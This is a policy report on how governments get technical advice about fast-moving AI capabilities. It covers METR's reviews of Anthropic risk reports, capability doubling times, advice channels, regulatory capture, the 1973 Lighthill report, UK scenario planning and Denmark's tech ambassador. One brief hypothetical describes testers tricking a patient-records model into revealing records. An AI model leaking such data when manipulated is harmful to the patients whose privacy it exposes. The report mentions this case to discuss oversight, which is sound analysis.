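# How governments get technical advice on fast-moving AI capabilities

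## What governments need to know about AI, and whom they ask

Governments write laws on artificial intelligence (AI), buy it, spend public money on the computers that run it, and try to protect hospitals and power grids from people who use it for hacking. Few ministers or civil servants can judge for themselves what the newest systems can do, so governments get technical advice from people who can. This advice covers what AI can do now, what it will probably do soon, and how sure anyone can be about either.

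Most of this advice concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which a few companies build and understand best. The advice matters most around a capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is large or fast enough to change what a government should decide. Slightly better chatbot summaries don't meet that standard, but a model that breaks into bank software without a skilled person guiding it does, because the people who defend banks then need different plans sooner.

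### Why the advice is hard to get

AI companies hold the best evidence about what their systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, points out that developers keep much of what they know about their products private, partly for commercial reasons.

Outside reviewers with access see more than a company publishes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has several times reviewed reports by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on the risks of its own systems. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without the company's redactions and received further evidence in writing and in conversation. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined a later Anthropic report on AI-accelerated AI research, the use of AI systems to build their successors faster. It found that Anthropic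 had not adequately supported its conclusion. The company had relied in part on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* lists the material behind that judgment, including the survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and five passages missing from the public version.

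A government without such access can only accept or reject the company's summary. Even when an outsider has access, readers of the outsider's report may not see the evidence. When METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it leaves officials with a conclusion and little of the evidence behind it.

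Governments also pay less than AI companies do, and those companies most want to hire the people who can interpret this kind of evidence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists better salaries for regulators among its remedies for industry influence. Meanwhile, officials who know that they lack expertise go to whoever has it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the dominant technology companies supplying it have a stake in the answers they give.

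Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. The commentator Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its Mythos model two months after that. Within about five months, even a careful evaluation of Opus 4.5 described a model two generations old. Measurements of the gap between models go out of date too. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail companies' closed models in hacking ability. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but 4 to 7 months in a later measurement, so any plan that assumed the longer lag allowed too much time.

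How far a yearly report falls behind before the next one appears depends on how quickly AI abilities double. If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. With a doubling time of 8 months, the ability will have grown by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, by the time the next report appears. With a doubling time of 4 months, the factor is 2^(12/4), or 8.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months |
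|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 15 months (a yearly report whose evidence closed 3 months before publication) | 3.7 | 13.5 |

These rates are assumptions, and measured rates vary with the skill and the period. The factor also applies to a measured quantity, such as the length of task a model can finish, so an eightfold increase does not mean the danger is eight times greater. But suppose models can do one-hour tasks when a report comes out. At the faster rate, they will be able to do tasks that take a full working day by the next edition, and a minister still quoting the old figure will understate what they can do.

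An adviser can keep advice useful for longer by reporting the rate of growth as well as the current level, so that readers can extrapolate. This works as long as the rate holds. If the doubling time falls from 8 months to 4 just after publication, a reader who extrapolates for a year at the old rate will underestimate the level by a factor of 2.8.

### The five channels

An advice channel is a standing route by which technical judgment reaches ministers or officials. Governments have mostly used five for AI.

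- A chief scientific adviser is one senior scientist who advises a head of government or a minister on the whole of science, AI included, usually with a small office in support.
- A tech ambassador is a diplomat whose posting is to technology companies instead of to a foreign state. Denmark has the best-known example.
- An expert council is a group of outside specialists whom a government or an international body appoints. Members usually keep their ordinary jobs, and some of those jobs are in AI companies.
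- A safety institute is a government body with technical staff who test frontier models. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some of this is pre-deployment testing, which happens before the company releases the model. Several institutes, including the UK's, have dropped "safety" from their names.
- The last channel is people from the companies themselves. A government can hire them outright or take them on secondment, a temporary posting in which the person still works for the original employer.

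People sometimes move between AI companies and government advisory roles. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, would also advise the government's AI taskforce.

### Testing for foresight

One test of any of these channels is whether its advisers foresaw jumps in AI capabilities. The standard needs to be strict because it is easy to give advisers too much credit in hindsight. An adviser showed foresight if their statement came before the jump, was specific enough to be proved wrong, got the direction and date right, and reached someone who could act on it.

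Many statements about AI, such as "AI will transform cyber security", are too vague to be proved wrong. A specific prediction, such as "By the end of next year, a model on public sale will find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without expert help", earns credit if it comes true because it could have been wrong. Dates matter too, since an adviser who predicts the right ability but expects it twenty years too late leaves the minister no better prepared.

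Planners sensibly use scenarios to test whether a policy would survive several different futures. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026), published in July 2026, reports on a set from the Government Office for Science, which supports the UK's chief scientific adviser. A scenario is a claim about what is plausible, not about what will happen. If five scenarios differ widely, one will probably resemble whatever comes next, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that its writers can forecast well.

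Advisers should be judged on false alarms as well as hits, or their best strategy is to warn constantly. Suppose two jumps in AI capabilities occur in ten years. One adviser warns every year, catching both jumps but raising eight false alarms. Another warns three times and catches one. Which adviser did better depends on the cost of preparing and the cost of an unforeseen jump. If preparing costs 1 unit each time and fully prevents the damage, while an unforeseen jump costs 20, a government that follows the first adviser pays 10 in total and one that follows the second pays 23. If an unforeseen jump costs only 5, the totals are 10 and 8, so the second adviser did better. These totals assume that officials keep acting on the first adviser's warnings after years of false alarms, which is doubtful.

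Delivery is the condition outsiders can check least often. A recent exception is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors. It is dated 29 November 2026, and the institute and the prime minister's office both published it online the next day, so anyone can compare its contents with later events.

Most advice to governments stays in meetings and internal notes, so outsiders cannot assess it. Assessing only the advice that governments release would be unreliable, because they have an incentive to release what makes them look prepared.

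### Testing for independence

The other question is how far the advice reflected industry framing, meaning the companies' own view of which questions matter, what counts as evidence and which remedies are realistic. Nobody can observe an adviser's thinking directly, but it is possible to find out who selects the advisers, who pays them, who supplies their evidence, who controls publication and who employs them next.

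The answers can differ widely within a single channel. A safety institute's staff may draw a public salary and still depend on a company for access to the model. An unpaid council member may owe the government nothing and have an employer with billions at stake. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding, or need a third party to fund them, and that companies help to fill the gap. As for the next employer, finance gives a sense of scale. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists, according to *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) by the law professor James Kwak.

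The people who first see a jump in AI capabilities are often the ones building the systems, so an adviser with no ties to any company may be neutral but six months behind. An adviser's ties to industry are therefore a reason to check the advice against other evidence, but not on their own a reason to think it wrong.

### Regulatory capture and its cultural form

The independence questions reflect a worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in 1971, writing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". In the traditional version, as ProMarket summarises it in an interview with Kwak, capture works through material rewards such as bribes, political donations and the prospect of a well-paid job.

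Wei and colleagues define capture more strictly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes failed lobbying, bad laws that no company asked for, and good laws that companies happened to want. The definition also covers rules that are too weak, whereas Stigler's followers worried mainly about incumbents who use strict rules to keep competitors out.

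Kwak described how an industry can get its way without any bargain. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that what suits the industry is good for the public. He names three mechanisms: people favour the views of those they see as their own group, those with higher status, and those in their social circle. One of his examples dates from 2010, when staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank. An executive from another office mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

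The status mechanism seems the most relevant to AI. Kwak cites an experiment in which people given "star" status in a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, although the researchers had in effect assigned that status at random. He adds that status has most influence where people find it hard to learn for themselves, which is clearly the case with frontier AI.

Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Officials always have several reasons for what they believe, and the industry's position is often a defensible reading of the public interest. Kwak concedes this difficulty, including in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). He replies that if governments guard only against what they can prove, they will be protected against bribery and nothing else. That seems right as a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't justify calling a particular official captured.

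### What 17 interviews found about AI policy

Wei and colleagues applied these ideas to US AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people in US civil society, three with EU think tanks and one with a UK think tank. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models (models that have many different uses). The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most.

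| Route of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Stressing some problems, data or remedies over others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and briefing policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Selectively sharing, withholding or distorting information | 9 |
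| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists and their coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favours for officials and campaigns | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the making of rules or standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting, at the top of the list, is close to what this report means by industry framing. Interviewees described companies that invoke a race with China, offer their own voluntary policies as the template for law, or pull the discussion into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this last tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows far more of them and can always produce new ones. This is a problem for technical advice, since technical detail is what the government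 was looking for.

Most of the interviewees did not think that US AI policy was already captured. They feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies that might use regulation against competitors. Nobody suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance, but there were hardly any AI regulators in early 2024. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many experts thought a route was important, not how much it influenced any decision.

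Later work using other methods is partly consistent with this. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Influence over narratives and knowledge was one of the two most frequent categories, and "regulation stifles innovation" was among the most common justifications. They call the situation an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Journalists also tend to write about misconduct more than its absence.

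In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on possible US AI rules. They found that, for comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The comments show no sign that companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, but the finding doesn't rule this out in private meetings, which leave no such record.

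### Which way a framing can lean

Companies have a motive to play down their systems, since a harmless product needs no regulation. They also have motives to exaggerate, because large claims about what is coming attract investors and support the argument that a country must not slow its own firms. Wei and colleagues heard about companies doing both, with talk of an arms race with China and assurances that engineers who really understand AI are not afraid of it. Some bold claims come true, so an official who dismisses them all as salesmanship will sometimes be wrong.

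Advisers from outside the companies also frame the issues in their own ways. Universities are the usual alternative, but most computer science faculty have at some point taken money from Big Tech or worked for it, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Academics who want public funds for computing also have a reason to tell ministers that the country is falling behind. Philanthropic funders pay for think tanks and fellowships, and often hold firm views on which risks deserve attention. RAND, a US research organisation, produced the interview study with money from its own donors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies as further groups that could pressure a regulator, since AI threatens their incomes.

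Security agencies' job is to look for adversaries, and they may prefer to keep a software flaw secret when a company or hospital would want it fixed. They can also classify their evidence, which prevents outsiders from checking whether they were right.

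## Single scientific advisers, from the Lighthill report to the UK's chief scientific adviser

An adviser with no ties to AI companies can still mislead a government about AI. Hardly any AI companies existed in September 1971, when Brian Flowers, chair of the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science, wrote to the mathematician James Lighthill. By the following July Lighthill had written a survey of the whole field. It is probably the best-known advice on AI that any British public body has received, and people still argue about how much damage it did.

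### Why the Research Council wanted an outsider

Accounts of the motive differ. Britain's two main centres of AI research, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted money for expensive American computers. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, a history drawn from the Royal Society's archives, stresses the cost and the SRC's worry that the research wasn't delivering the promised results. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, stresses quarrels at Edinburgh. Howe, who took over one of the groups there in 1970, recalls that the department's founders had disagreed from the outset about what AI was for. Donald Michie wanted to design intelligent robots, while Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had changed fields, wanted to use computers to understand the mind. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, writes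 that the SRC wanted a justification for ending its support of Michie's laboratory.

All three accounts could be true. Whatever the motive, Flowers deliberately chose someone from outside the field. The SRC already had specialist committees, and it wanted a view that other non-specialists could use. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work in fluid dynamics. He presented his report as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and correspondence, and he thanked about fifty people for their help, including Michie and the leading Americans. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) reported finding in Lighthill's papers an estimate of 39 whole days' work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. He also found that the SRC had steered Lighthill before he began, so the report was less independent than it looked.

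### Three kinds of AI and a verdict on each

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) gives both sides of the argument, since the SRC published the survey with four replies. Lighthill sorted all AI research into three categories by long-term purpose.

| Category | What it covered | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products | Respectable results, far short of the promises; best pursued close to a practical problem |
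| B: building robots, the "bridge" between A and C | Devices and programs that imitate human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks | Failing, and without good reasons for doing it |
| C: computer studies of the central nervous system | Models of how brains see, remember and use language | Respectable results, mostly in psychology; best pursued close to experimental data |

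Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments. If a program has 10 options at each step, it must check a million (10^6) sequences to look 6 steps ahead and a trillion (10^12) to look 12 steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only 3 steps further in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by 10.

Programmers got round this by building existing human knowledge of a problem into their programs. A program called Dendral was fairly good at inferring the structure of molecules from laboratory readings because its makers had given it a great deal of knowledge about chemistry. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, and Lighthill credited this mostly to the human skill behind their rules for judging a position. He concluded that specialised programs could succeed,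 but he found the evidence "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs".

To his credit, Lighthill dealt with the best evidence against him. Terry Winograd at MIT had just written a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table, and some researchers said it had revived their hopes. Lighthill praised the work at length, but pointed out that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and that the combinatorial explosion would stand in the way of anything broader.

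Lighthill was less careful in other passages. He speculated that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children, which was of no obvious use to the Research Council.

### The replies and the television debate

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, thought Lighthill's categories predetermined his verdict. If robot-building is only a bridge between automation and brain science, it can be justified only by what it contributes to those two fields. Sutherland said that B should stand for basic research into what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it.

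John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, made the same objection more sharply in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that the scheme had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem-solving apart from its uses and from how brains do it. He also caught a technical mistake that a newcomer with two months to spend could easily make. Lighthill had assumed that a chess program's skill lay in how it scored positions, but experiments had shown that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more.

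Researchers were divided over Lighthill's report. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with it, as did Longuet-Higgins, who coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply for the work he thought worth doing. McCarthy conceded that much AI research consisted of getting a computer to do something new without explaining how it worked. Michie defended Edinburgh and asked for more money for computers. In the 1980s he was still complaining that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty, and had shown too little interest in experts abroad.

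In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents: Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had left Edinburgh three years earlier. The programme description, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, includes the motion and describes Lighthill as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. McCarthy began his notes for the evening, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), with his complaint about the missing subject, writing that Lighthill had not recognised it even as an idea that needed refuting.

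Agar found that Michie, in a report for the SRC in the mid-1960s, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark on it between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map of the field, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose laboratory it harmed.

### How good the forecast was

Unlike most advisers, Lighthill specified the period his forecast covered, the 25 years to about 1997, and the forecast held up better than his critics usually acknowledge. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill countered with the view, widely held among those who had studied the work, that highly general learning systems with large stores of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth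 century, and this proved correct. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that chess programs would be much better by 1978.

Some of Lighthill's narrower judgments proved wrong. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", but banks had machines reading handwritten cheques before the end of the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, just as his forecast period was ending. He also expected AI to break up, with each part joining the field where people applied it. The reverse happened at Edinburgh in 1998, when the university merged its departments of AI, cognitive science and computer science.

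His more serious mistake was about general-purpose programs. From 25 years of evidence he concluded that programs succeed to the extent that people build detailed knowledge of the problem into them. This was a fair summary of the programs he had seen, but today's general-purpose models break the rule. They learn from enormous numbers of examples, and one model can write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry. Lighthill never claimed that his rule would hold for ever. He refused to consider anything beyond 2000 because he thought such speculation was too uncertain to guide research decisions. But basic research often takes longer than that to produce useful results, so the cut-off excluded much of the case for category B before he had considered it.

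Lighthill approved of Longuet-Higgins's work, which fell under category C in his scheme, the study of brains. Longuet-Higgins's group built an early neural network in 1969, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). Longuet-Higgins also supervised the doctorate of Geoffrey Hinton, whose later research on neural networks underlies present AI systems. Contrary to Lighthill's expectations, this work went on to help produce the kind of general-purpose programs he had found so discouraging.

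Agar traces the verdict to a principle Lighthill held all his life, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Before Cambridge he had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government aeronautics laboratory, and he had once delayed a paper for sixteen months so that engine designers could follow it. The principle had served him very well in aeronautics, but applied to AI, it counted against any research whose purpose was to understand intelligence in general. He reached this view without persuasion from any AI company. His client, the SRC, had also steered him in that direction, so nobody can say how much of the verdict was his own.

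### How much the report caused

The strongest claims about the Lighthill report's effects come from people who lived through them. Bundy (2019), a researcher who joined Edinburgh in 1971, says in the abstract of a talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, that the report drastically reduced AI funding across the world. Howe describes a massive, decade-long loss of confidence among British academics and, to a lesser extent, American ones. Bushell says that British money for basic AI research dried up quickly.

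Haigh disputes the international part of the story. He notes that membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, almost tripling during what people now call the first AI winter. American military funding for AI did become harder to get, but Congress had passed a law in 1973 that barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. The law followed from the Vietnam War and had nothing to do with Lighthill. Membership is an imperfect measure, since a field can gain enthusiasts while its best laboratories lose money. Haigh allows that the elite sites may have suffered, but the worldwide version of the story still looks weak.

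The British version is much stronger, though the staffing figures cited for it partly reflect other causes. By 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff. But in 1974, after its own review, the university had broken up the old structure and given Michie a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins had left for Sussex. Two more leading researchers moved to computer science in 1979. Some of the shrinkage therefore came from an internal quarrel, and a department so divided might have lost its grants even without Lighthill's report. In a letter of November 1982, Lighthill took credit for the outcome, saying that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by letting the university sideline Michie.

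Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, Britain's response to a large Japanese computing project, and Edinburgh's AI staff rose from 4 to 15. Edinburgh Prolog, a version of the programming language Prolog that David Warren had developed at Edinburgh while funding was scarce, had strongly influenced the Japanese project.

Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before the SRC printed the survey, so even in this well-documented case the published text omits part of the advice that the SRC received. Those comments never became public, and they presumably bore most directly on who would lose money.

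### The chief scientific adviser

Unlike Lighthill, who advised once on one subject and then returned to Cambridge, the UK's government chief scientific adviser holds a permanent post covering every subject. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, Prime Minister Harold Wilson created the post in 1966 and gave it to the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. Ministers had used personal scientific advisers before, notably Frederick Lindemann, who advised Winston Churchill during the Second World War and divided opinion across Whitehall.

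The government usually recruits a leading scientist from outside the civil service. The adviser reports to the prime minister and to the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service. No law defines the role, so its influence depends heavily on whether the prime minister wants to listen. In an emergency, the adviser can have very close access to the prime minister, as David King did when they met at least once a day during the six weeks of the 2001 foot-and-mouth crisis. The adviser also attends the government's emergency committee and co-chairs the group of scientists that advises it. When the matter concerns national security, only experts with clearance can take part, so the group is smaller. That restriction could well apply to AI-assisted hacking.

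Most ministries have a departmental chief scientific adviser, as do the devolved governments. The government's chief scientific adviser helps recruit them and set their objectives, and the network meets every week. More than 70 scientific committees work alongside this network. The chief adviser also heads the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and studies long-term questions.

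This arrangement guards against some of what went wrong in 1972. John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". Lighthill had given only his own opinion. With a network, a specialist can correct a newcomer's mistake about chess programs before it reaches a minister. But somebody still has to choose which experts to hear and how to summarise their disagreements, and that person's own discipline can affect those choices. Many chief advisers have come from medicine. A medical scientist may reasonably expect trials before treatment and distrust an effect that nobody has measured. This caution is useful with drugs, but it is slow for a technology whose abilities can double within months.

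### What the Office expected in 2023

The Government Office for Science worked on frontier AI from April to September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held that November. Its paper on the future risks of frontier AI drew on more than 50 experts and set out possible futures as far as 2030. The Office developed these further in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. It consulted over 70 people from industry, universities and policymaking across the two documents.

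Several of the Office's statements from that time lend themselves to a check against the position in December 2026.

- **Nobody had agreed on how to measure dangerous abilities.** The 2023 paper noted that universally agreed metrics did not exist for particularly dangerous or helpful characteristics. For at least one important ability, speeding up AI research, this was still so in 2026, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey showed.
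- **Policy would have to act.** Most of the experts thought that governments would need to intervene to control the risks and secure the benefits. This is a judgment about what ought to happen, and events by themselves can't refute it.
- **None of the futures would be largely benign.** The Office left such futures out deliberately, because the experts expected trouble without intervention. The period runs to 2030, so the verdict has to wait.
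- **The scenarios had limits.** Experts had reviewed them quickly and could have missed evidence, and the Office added that AI was developing fast and unpredictably. This was correct. In 2026 it replaced the set, explaining that AI capabilities, investment and adoption had all risen significantly and that geopolitics had shifted dramatically.

These statements were sensible but showed little foresight by the standard set out earlier. The warning about measurement was specific and useful, but it described the situation in 2023. None of the others gave both an ability and a date, so a minister could not have used them to judge when to expect a capability jump.

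A minister who read the scenarios as the range of likely futures would also be too pessimistic, because the set omits benign ones. If the true chance of a largely benign 2030 was 30%, for example, the scenarios covered at most 70% of what might happen, and all of that was gloomy. The omission is reasonable for testing policies, since the aim is to see how they hold up when things go wrong.

Industry experts took part, and the scenarios fit the industry's claim that the technology is about to become immensely powerful, though they don't look like simple reassurance from the companies. They would also suit a university researcher who wanted the government to take risk seriously, so it's impossible to tell from their tone alone whose framing prevailed.

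Another weakness was the delay in publication. The Office developed the scenarios in 2023 but did not publish the full report until 2025, at least 15 months after the work ended. In 15 months, an ability that doubles every 8 months grows almost fourfold. Officials got the scenarios earlier than the public, and the Office says that departments used them widely.

### Can a scenario be wrong?

The Government Office for Science's new set, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which Aldane reported in July 2026, again has five futures for 2030: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, signed the foreword. One annex covers how AI capabilities might develop, and another covers what has changed since the earlier report, which is good practice and rare. The document carries a notice that it is not a statement of government policy.

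Five months is too short to judge a set of futures for 2030. A harder problem is that if each future is said only to be plausible, it is hard to see what could happen that would prove that claim wrong.

A single scenario of this kind, such as Take-Off, is almost impossible to refute because it does not claim to predict what will happen. It can still contradict itself, for example by assuming a great deal of computing power and too little electricity to run it. The whole set also fails if the world in 2030 resembles none of the five scenarios, which is more likely than it may seem. If planners pick five big uncertainties and allow two outcomes for each, there are 2^5, or 32, combinations, and five scenarios describe fewer than one in six of them. A careful choice will cover the most likely combinations, but readers have to trust that the planners knew which those were.

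Giving each future a probability would make the set much easier to judge, because its error could be measured. One common measure, the Brier score, takes the probability given to each outcome, subtracts 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest, squares the results and adds them up. Lower scores are better. An office that had no idea and gave all five futures 20% would score 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 whichever one came about. If it gave 60% to the right one and 10% to each of the others, it would score 0.20. If it gave only 5% to the right one and split the rest evenly, it would score about 1.13, which is worse than if it had given all five the same probability.

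Planners have good reasons to avoid assigning probabilities to AI scenarios. A government estimate of a 15% chance of an AI take-off would be front-page news, and departments might then prepare only for the most likely future, when the exercise is meant to make them think about several. But the chief adviser's network already helps to compile the National Risk Register, which, according to the Institute for Government, covers emergencies with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. Officials can't apply that threshold without estimating probabilities. If they can do it for floods and chemical attacks, they could at least try it privately for AI and check their estimates in 2030.

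### The Council for Science and Technology

The chief scientific adviser also co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology, an independent board that advises the prime minister on questions that cut across departments. In October 2026 it took up AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to use and control AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that the council urged the government to draw up a plan and warned that without urgent action the UK risked becoming a high-value customer for AI.

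The word "customer" implies that dependence is a commercial problem as well as a security one. Few people who know the subject are neutral about the remedy. British chip designers, data-centre builders and university laboratories could gain from national investment, while American AI companies would prefer the UK to keep buying from them. Readers of the advice therefore need to know who employs each member, what shares they hold, and whether the cost evidence came from firms that hope to win the contracts.

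The advice also rests on an assumption about how far ahead the leading foreign companies will stay. If they keep a long lead, a country with only second-rate models of its own gives up a great deal. If open-weight models stay a few months behind, buying or downloading models may be adequate for most public services, and the remaining reasons for sovereignty are security and bargaining power. Ministers need to estimate that gap, and how quickly it might change, before they decide how much to spend on closing it.

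### From advising on AI to spreading it

In July 2026 the Cabinet Office press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that Patrick Vallance would chair the prime minister's new AI Taskforce. Vallance had been chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then science minister, a post he left before this appointment (Saran, 2026, *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*).

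The taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy. It is meant to transform public services and increase growth, and it leads AI adoption in the public sector. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. The taskforce reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The same central office took over responsibility for the AI Security Institute.

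The government's model is the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020. The investor Kate Bingham chaired it, although the press release says that Vallance is best known for leading it. Vallance had pressed for its creation and stayed on as chief scientific adviser while Bingham's team bought the vaccines and a separate medicines regulator decided whether each one was safe enough to use. In 2026 Vallance moved into a delivery role like Bingham's.

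There are good arguments for putting a scientist in the role. Someone who has to make AI work in hospitals will find out where it fails, while advisers who only read evaluations may not. Vallance also knows how government handles scientific evidence and has direct access to the prime minister. The older post was never purely advisory either, since chief scientific advisers also help to shape research and innovation policy.

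But the two jobs come with different incentives. Suppose several departments buy a model for handling patient records, and a month later testers find that outsiders can trick it into revealing the records. A chief scientific adviser can recommend suspending the contracts and lose nothing, while the chair of a taskforce meant to promote adoption would be recommending a setback to his own programme. Vallance might well do it anyway, but the prime minister would still be wise to ask the chief scientific adviser too, since that post carries no target for how much AI the government uses.

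## Denmark's tech ambassador and the envoys that followed

In 2017 Denmark tried to keep up with technology by sending a diplomat to tech companies. Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the plan that January at a conference on the future of the foreign service. He argued that technology affected society so much that it had become a matter of foreign policy (McGinty, 2017). In May he gave the post to Casper Klynge, a career diplomat and former ambassador to Indonesia. The ministry named the project TechPlomacy.

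### Why send an ambassador to a company?

Samuelsen justified the post by pointing to the power of technology companies. He said in an interview reported by The Local (2017) that Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries" and had become "a type of new nations". He wrote in HuffPost that the post was not symbolic and promised resources for it at headquarters and abroad.

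People often supported this with figures that make the companies look bigger than they are. SBS's *Denmark to appoint ambassador to Google, Apple and Microsoft*, for example, compared Apple's annual revenue with the gross domestic product (GDP) of Chile and Portugal. GDP counts only the value a country adds in a year, while revenue counts the full price of everything a company sells, including parts it bought from others. A company that buys $600 of components and sells the finished phone for $1,000 has $1,000 of revenue but adds only $400 to GDP.

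Denmark's lack of bargaining power is a better argument for having a tech ambassador. The country had 5.8 million people in 2019 and fewer than 0.3% of Facebook's users, according to a *New York Times* profile of Klynge. A company risks little by annoying a market of that size, and an ambassador at least makes Denmark harder to ignore. Klynge himself argued in a 2018 interview with the *Mountain View Voice* that nobody questions the need for an embassy to the United States, and that the technology industry might have more influence than many countries.

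An obvious objection to the post is that companies, unlike countries, have to obey the law wherever they operate, and Denmark helps write that law through the European Union. Treating them as foreign powers could give them a status they don't have. Jeppe Kofod, who followed Samuelsen as foreign minister, told the *Times* that the purpose was for democratic governments to set limits for the industry "and not the other way around". That answers part of the objection, since an ambassador can deliver warnings as well as invitations. But legislators can set limits without an embassy, so the case for the post depends on what the ambassador learns or persuades companies to do.

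### How the companies received Klynge

Klynge, unusually frank for a diplomat, told the Mountain View Voice that there were "big, big differences between the companies" in their willingness to deal with him. He said he had met with obliviousness, but was reluctant to say from whom. By the time of the *Times* profile, more than two years after his appointment, he had never met Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google or Tim Cook of Apple. Danish officials compared dealing with the companies to dealing with an opaque new superpower.

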